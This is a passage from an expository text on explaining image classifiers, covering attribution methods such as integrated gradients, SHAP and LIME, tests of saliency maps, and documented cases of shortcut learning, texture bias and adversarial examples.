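Sundararajan and colleagues defended this formula by listing properties that any attribution method should have. One is completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Another is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. The earlier networks A and B are such a pair. They solve exclusive-or with very different weights, but when both cells are lit, the gradient is −1 for each cell in either network. Two well-known methods,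 DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can give different scores for equivalent networks. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad, which averages a map over noisy copies of the input, does satisfy implementation invariance.

Any route from the baseline to the input gives a method with the listed properties, but the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network recognises a panda by its black patches.

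### Shapley values and LIME

Averaging over several routes also satisfies these properties, and this leads to Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Start with every input feature switched off and switch them on one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in output that it causes. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

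φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of (output just after i switches on − output just before)

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted this to machine learning under the name SHAP, with approximations that avoid going through every order. Exact calculation is impractical for images, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input features, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of those runs also use mixtures of the picture and the baseline that are unlike anything in the training data.

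Suppose a network has two input features and both are on. If the network computes AND (both on), the first feature to switch on adds 0 to the output and the second adds 1. If it computes OR (at least one on), the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its average score is 0.5 under either rule. The scores alone don't show whether the network needs both features or only one.

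Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because the second is never smaller on the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values assign half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

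*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) took a different approach with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which uses only the classifier's outputs and needs no access to its internal workings.

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies in which a random selection of patches is grey, and run the classifier on each.
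3. Give each copy z a weight of π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f from the patches present, by minimising the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ lists the patches as 1 for present and 0 for grey. Let it use only a small number of patches, such as ten.

LIME's explanation is the set of patches with the largest positive weights in g. It replaces the network with a template that a person can read, but only for images close to one photograph. Producing an explanation for the image network Inception took about ten minutes per photograph in 2016. Inception misclassified one acoustic guitar as electric, and the map highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

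Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 percent of them. They also noted that no selection of patches can explain a classifier that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", and that no linear model is faithful if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the photograph. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

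The AND and OR rules show how much depends on the weights in step 3. The table gives the two features' scores when both are on. The linear model used here for LIME includes a constant.

| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one feature at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
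| LIME, almost no weight on the case with both off | about 1 and 1 | about 0 and 0 |

Covering features distinguishes the two rules, but its result for OR could suggest that neither feature matters, because when one is covered the other still satisfies the rule. LIME's scores agree with Shapley values or with covering, depending on how far from the original input it samples. Each score is correct by its definition, so a user has to know the definition to read the map.

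### Huskies and wolves

The best-known demonstration of a heat map comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a linear model that used features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

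They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it made its decisions. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow.

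| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier was bad on purpose, so the experiment shows that people can recognise a planted flaw when a map highlights it, not that LIME discovered a flaw in a working system. This flaw was also easy to recognise, because snow is easy to see and obviously has nothing to do with an animal's species. The same students answered twice, and no comparison group saw the photographs again without maps, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is large, and later researchers used maps to find shortcuts that nobody had planted.

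### Checks with random weights and random labels

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on the network, since a program that only traces edges also highlights the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two checks for detecting such maps.

In the first check, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception network with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on it. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, no matter how much of the network was random.

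With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores became scrambled almost immediately. The 3 by 3 grid shows why. For a linear classifier and a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the value of its cell. The left block below shows nine arbitrary weights, and the right block shows the resulting map for an X.

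```
 2 -1  3       2  0  3
-2 -1  1       0 -1  0
-3  2  1      -3  0  1
```

The map has the shape of an X because the drawing does. Dark cells always score 0, whatever their weights, so only the signs and sizes of the other scores depend on the classifier. Many people who look at such a map will notice the shape first.

In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on them until it had memorised over 95 percent of the wrong labels. The network could only guess the labels of new digits. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

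*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the first check depends on the images. In specially built tasks, each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both methods passed, so this version of the check gave no reason to prefer one over the other. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared also passed the weight check on a simple network with synthetic images.

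These replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation as a method, since it can depend on the weights in some cases. But they don't make the maps that stayed the same on Inception any more reliable. Ordinary photographs often have one prominent object, and in those a user cannot tell whether a map explains the classification or only traces the object's edges.

Researchers still use the weight check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new type of image network, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the check can rule out a map but can't show that it is faithful. A useless method that displayed the network's weights in scrambled order would also pass, since its output would change with the weights.

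### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a heat map is faithful, removing its highest-scoring pixels should harm the network's performance more than removing other pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this test because a photograph with thousands of pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. Performance may therefore fall because the picture is strange, regardless of which pixels were removed.

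Sara Hooker and colleagues responded to this problem in 2019 in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the top-scoring pixels in all the training and test photographs with a uniform colour and trained a new network from scratch. Because the new network had learned from photographs with replaced pixels, a fall in its accuracy had to come from lost information. Retraining improved accuracy so much that a new network classified more than 60 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly even with a random 90 percent of the pixels replaced.

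Removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did no more harm than removing pixels at random. Only two methods clearly did better than chance. Both make maps from many noisy copies of the photograph, then one averages the squared scores and the other measures how much the scores vary.

The main reply is that retraining tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value in the training data, and a network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first pixel. If researchers remove that pixel and retrain, the new network uses the second pixel and is just as accurate, so the faithful map appears to have failed. In 2022, Yao Rong and colleagues pointed out that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the removed pixels follow a bird's outline, the new network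 can recognise the bird from the hole.

Retraining therefore measures how much information about the class is in the highlighted pixels but not in the rest of the picture. This is useful for someone who wants to know what a data set contains. Testing the original trained network is a more direct way to find out what that network used, but the objection about strange pictures then applies again.

### The impossibility theorems

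In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if one network's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The researchers proved that for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, a user of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output would respond to a change in an input feature, or whether the model relies on a feature that it should ignore.

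Exclusive-or illustrates the difficulty. The output is 0 when both cells are lit, the same as when both are dark. With the dark grid as the baseline, completeness requires the two cells' scores to add up to 0. The cells are interchangeable, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give each of them 0. A network that ignored its input and always output 0 would get the same scores, even though switching off either cell in the exclusive-or network changes the output to 1.

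The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. In this example it gives −1 for each cell, correctly indicating that dimming either one would raise the output. The theorems also concern what may happen somewhere in a large class of models. A particular trained network may behave better, but the scores alone don't show whether it does. Completeness ensures that the scores account for the difference from the baseline, but many users want to know what would happen if the input changed.

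Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the exact question, then running the network on inputs changed to answer it. For exclusive-or, this takes two extra runs, with a different cell switched off in each. For a photograph, the user has to choose which changes to try, and a heat map may be a reasonable guide.

### Whether maps help people

*HIVE*, a 2022 paper by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested whether heat maps and other explanations help people catch a network's mistakes. In its studies, nearly 1,000 participants saw predictions with explanations and judged whether the predictions were right. Some explanations were heat maps, made with Grad-CAM or one other method, and others showed similar examples. The explanations made people inclined to believe the network even when it was wrong, and did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

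Earlier studies by the methods' developers had been more encouraging. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks, even when both gave the same predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online, 100 for each version of the test, to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0 percent accurate on its original test data but only 57.3 percent accurate on new websites. The second scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. After seeing which words each classifier used, most people chose the second, even though the original test scores favored the first.

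The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks were different. In the developers' studies, people compared classifiers, and in the text study they could spot words that had nothing to do with religion. In *HIVE*, they had to judge individual predictions. When a network confuses two breeds of dog, its map may highlight the dog's face, as it would for a correct answer. The map shows which part of the image influenced the prediction, but not how. Heat maps are therefore better suited to a developer looking for a recurring flaw than to a doctor deciding whether to believe one diagnosis.

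### Evaluations in 2026

Heat maps are still in everyday use. In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM, five of its variants and other visualisation methods to a network that counts bacterial colonies. They concluded that the network makes errors mainly because clusters of three or more colonies look alike, and less because there are few training examples of large clusters. Among these variants, HiResCAM multiplies activations and gradients position by position, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradients first. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern of variation in the activations and does not use the class score, so its map is the same whichever class the user asks about.

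Other researchers want to replace the heat map with a quantity that has a clearer meaning. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, describe the quantities behind many maps as heuristic. They measure how much a small change δ to an image x alters all the class probabilities together. To a good approximation, this is ½ δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix. They use F(x) to find the directions of change to which the network is most sensitive, then split the image into a part along these directions and a remainder. In their experiments, disturbing the sensitive part affected the network's confidence and accuracy more than disturbing the remainder.

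With only two classes, the method comes close to the plain gradient. If s is the difference between the two scores, then

F(x) = p₁p₂ ∇s ∇sᵀ

so there is just one sensitive direction, the gradient of s. The factor p₁p₂ is 0.25 when the classes are equally probable, but only about 0.002 when one of them has a probability of 0.998. A confident network therefore appears insensitive, much like the function that is flat at x = 2. Sengupta and Anastasio make clear that they measure local sensitivity and don't identify the tissue that caused a diagnosis.

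In *ConwayNet*, a preprint from November 2026, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) tested the difference between sensitivity and reliance. They added a fixed rule to the layers of several networks that adjusts each neuron according to the input activity around it. The rule is modelled on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. They trained the networks on handwritten digits and made gradient maps. Then they replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise, and measured the accuracy.

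| Network | Gradient map favours | Accuracy with noise on the digit | Accuracy with noise on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with the rule | the digit, strongly | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, without the rule | the digit, less strongly | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected, with the rule | the digit | 85.3% | 79.8% |

For the convolutional network with the rule, the map and the noise test agree. The fully connected network's maps also centre on the digit, but noise on the background harms it more than noise on the digit does. Cohen and Gilmore traced this mismatch to the added rule, which reads the image directly and is most sensitive near the strokes. When they blocked the backward pass through the rule, the gradient almost vanished. The map therefore showed the sensitivity built into the rule, not what the learned weights relied on.

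The ordinary convolutional network showed the same mismatch in a milder form. Its gradient was about three times as high per pixel on the digit as on the background, but noise on the background reduced its accuracy more than noise on the digit did. Before training, the ratio was about twelve, so the untrained network produced the more reassuring map. Adebayo and colleagues had warned about this kind of failure eight years earlier.

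Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to removing pixels also applies to the noise test. The backgrounds in the training images were plain black, so noise there is unfamiliar and may look like extra strokes. It can therefore lower a network's accuracy even if the network makes little use of the background in clean images. The results show that the gradient maps failed to predict which disturbance would do more harm, but they don't show how much the networks use the background in clean images.

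## Networks that rely on the wrong patterns, and how this was found

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the two no longer occur together. The snow in the husky experiment was a shortcut that researchers planted. Shortcuts that nobody planted are harder to find because test data usually come from the same collection as the training data and contain the same coincidences, so a network that relies on a shortcut can still do very well on its test.

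In a popular story, an army network appeared to have learned to find tanks in photographs, until someone noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the network was only detecting the weather. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, so it counts only as an anecdote.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than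 to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tested a less accurate program that learned rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalled that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later lecture, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

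The rule would probably have passed any test on records from the same hospitals. Using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because asthma patients sent home would have missed the treatment that kept their death rate low.

Nobody showed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks "certainly" had, while Caruana's 2017 slides use "probably". The researchers could have fixed this problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that a person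 could see and change.

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the old data sets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a learned curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and the last sum covers a few pairs of inputs. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, so making the model readable reduced accuracy only slightly.

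The curves showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the earlier project. An expert can set such a curve to zero or redraw it. Deleting asthma from a neural network's inputs is less reliable, because the network might still learn part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 inputs.

### The tag on the horse photographs

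Researchers often name this kind of failure after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts apparently confirmed his ability, but Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans behaviour" in machine learning as another name for relying on a shortcut.

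Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of objects. They compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patches of a picture with hand-designed formulas and then applies a learned linear template. The two ranked photographs with horses above those without almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher-vector classifier.

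The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's heat map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants of the contest had noticed the tags for years.

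Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the older classifier no longer detected a horse. It also mistakenly detected a horse in a picture of a sports car in a meadow after they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. The classifier that relied on this famous shortcut was therefore not a neural network, and even it needed other patterns, such as the hurdles at riding competitions, to recognize the four-fifths of horse photographs that had no tag.

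The network had a shortcut of its own, which people missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. A program called SpRAy found it by making a heat map for every photograph in a class, shrinking the maps to the same size and grouping similar ones. A person could then look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the edges of the picture. Because the network accepts only square inputs, the researchers had padded oblong photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Padding the photographs differently strongly changed its output.

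Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not rely on the copyright tag because it had already been trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset, where it learned what animals look like. That earlier training could not prevent it from relying on the blue strips, which appeared only when the researchers prepared the new photographs.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Data from different hospitals can differ in ways unrelated to disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on new X-rays from both and on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

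| Source of the X-rays | Number | With pneumonia | AUC of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 0.805 |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 154,516 | 10.3% | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% | 0.815 |

The counts are for the whole collections, and the AUC values for Mount Sinai and the NIH come from the X-rays kept for testing. The network scores much higher on the combined X-rays than on those of either hospital alone, because in the combined set the hospital is already a good guide to the diagnosis. About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. A program that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, orders a random pair of a sick and a healthy patient correctly 73 percent of the time. In another 25 percent of pairs,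 both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on the test X-rays.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information, so they also changed the training data. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

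This experiment is better evidence than the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815, since Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams built data sets with an even worse flaw. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced the usual method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). All 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection of figures from scientific papers and other online sources, while all the X-rays without it came from the NIH. Any difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on these data lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

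Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make X-rays from the collection without COVID-19 look like they came from the collection with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers.

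DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers directly by swapping them between X-rays with and without COVID-19. A marker in the style of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so editing the picture didn't by itself explain the change. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections stood or lay in different positions.

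Testing a network in another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions also differed between the Spanish collections, so a network could still use this shortcut there. A network can also recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. If more men than women have the disease in both places, using sex as a clue will raise the network's score in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

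### Shape against texture

A copyright tag is clearly the wrong reason to recognise a horse, but whether a network should recognise a cat by its outline or its fur is less clear. Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

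The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The figures count only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
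| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learned to prefer texture from the training photographs, in which fur and other small patterns are often enough to identify the class. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70 percent of the time. They repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, which made its texture useless as a clue. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time, so the preference for texture was not built into its design. It also classified most kinds of distorted images more accurately.

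The test images may have favoured texture. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the whole picture, including the background, while the cat's outline occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) gave ResNet-50 the same images with the background masked. With no change to the network, its share of shape choices rose from 21 to 66 percent. Halving the size of the masked figures raised it to 88 percent, because shrinking a figure reduces its area proportionally more than the length of its outline.

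Wolff and Wolff trained small networks on artificial images with simple shapes, colours and textures. The networks generally relied on whichever pattern covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, colour or texture, but they relied on it less when it varied more or was missing from some examples of its class. In a test with conflicting cues, the percentage of answers that follow each cue therefore depends partly on how much of each cue the researchers put into the pictures.

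### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues repeated the objection about backgrounds in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and added two more. The supposed textures contained pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair's outline. The people in the original experiment had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

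Their own experiment weakened one cue at a time and left the others largely in place. They cut pictures into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

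| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that ordinary convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture. The result varied with the type of image. Networks that classify medical images were affected most by the loss of colour, and texture mattered more for classifying aerial and satellite images than for everyday photographs or medical images.

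The two methods can give different answers for the same network. Suppose a network gives a class 2 points if the shape matches and 3 points if the texture matches. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" scores 3 and "cat" scores 2, so the network chooses the texture every time. If an ordinary cat picture loses its texture, "cat" still scores 2 and "elephant" scores 0, so the suppression test would show no loss of accuracy. A conflict between cues shows which one has more influence when both are present, whereas suppression shows how accurately the network classifies using the cues that remain. A network that can use either cue will do well under suppression regardless of which has more influence, like the OR rule with one feature covered.

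The results also depend on how strongly each feature is suppressed. Burgert and colleagues measured that shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the original shape information in the pictures, while smoothing left about half of the texture. The low score for local shape therefore followed a much stronger change than the high score for texture. In another experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had removed nearly all texture by showing only silhouettes or edges, and networks did much worse than people. But those pictures were also very unlike the training photographs, so that experiment doesn't settle how much networks rely on texture either. Shuffling has the same drawback, since it creates artificial edges between the squares.

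Tests that suppressed two cues at once give Burgert and colleagues some further support, since networks did best when only shape remained. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture no longer looks defensible. But a network with basic training still differs a great deal from people. When local shape was disrupted, people kept about three-quarters of their accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept about a quarter.

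### Adversarial examples

People can see all the patterns described so far once someone points them out, but adversarial examples suggest that networks also use patterns people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a network misclassify it. A changed photograph often looks exactly like the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013.

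A single dot product is enough to show how such a small change can have a large effect. Let the attacker change each input value by at most ε, always in the direction of its weight. The score becomes

w · (x + ε sign(w)) = w · x + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels, weights of 1 or −1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score rises by 100 if each change has the same sign as its weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 1. This is why a network may tolerate noise but fail when an attacker coordinates the changes. In a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights and may repeat the step several times.

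Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as defects, perhaps caused by too little training data. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the class. For two classes, let y be 1 or −1 and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern is present, with an average of zero. The pattern is useful if

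average of y f(x) > 0

and it is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that the attacker may make:

average of the minimum over δ of y f(x + δ) > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful pattern, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from useful but non-robust patterns alone.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
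2. For every training photograph they picked a class at random and changed the photograph slightly until the network chose that class.
3. They labelled the changed photograph with the chosen class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with a dog called a cat and a ship called a frog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

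The new network classified 63 percent of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 95 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing. The visible dog in a picture labelled "cat" could hardly have taught the network what a cat looks like, so the slight changes must have carried information about real cats.

In a stricter version, the new class depended on the old one, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would then misclassify every normal dog, but the new network still got 44 percent right.

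If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network can classify accurately using patterns that people would never recognise as reasons. Unlike the copyright tag, such a pattern also works on new photographs from the same source and fails mainly when someone tampers with them. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that these patterns would work on photographs taken elsewhere. The result also makes networks harder to explain, because a heat map or a list of recognisable features can look complete while leaving out part of what the network used.

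The online journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on these examples learned nothing useful about normal photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are plain defects. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such cases can exist and said their claim did not cover every adversarial example.

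Eric Wallace questioned what networks learn from the mislabelled collection. He trained a new network on unaltered photographs that a partly trained network had misclassified, using the wrong answers as labels. The new network classified about half of the normal test photographs correctly. A network can therefore learn much of what another network has learned from that network's wrong answers, even without any invisible changes to the pictures. Wallace's result makes the original one less surprising but is compatible with it, since the wrong answers must also have followed some pattern in the photographs. Gabriel Goh pointed out that some visible patterns could have leaked into the version with random labels. This objection is weak against the stricter version, so the stricter version is better evidence.

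### Where the problem stands

Better training has reduced some of these differences between networks and people. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, the network closest to people was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Written words in a picture can still fool it. The researchers suggest that captions encourage a network to learn what objects are as well as how their surfaces look, but they did not isolate this cause from other differences, such as CLIP's training data.

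Models that answer questions about pictures can also take shortcuts. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an early model that learned to detect whether a window had drapes. It examined only a small patch of the picture at a time, so its developers could follow where it looked. It looked first towards the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because bedroom windows in the training data often had drapes.

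Paul Gavrikov and colleagues gave pictures with conflicting shape and texture to more recent models that combine an image network with a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), they report that these models often favored shape more than their image networks did alone. Changing only the wording of the question could move the share of shape answers from 49 to 72 percent. The preference therefore depends on the wording as well as the weights, so a single percentage is a poor guide to how a chat model will treat a picture in use.

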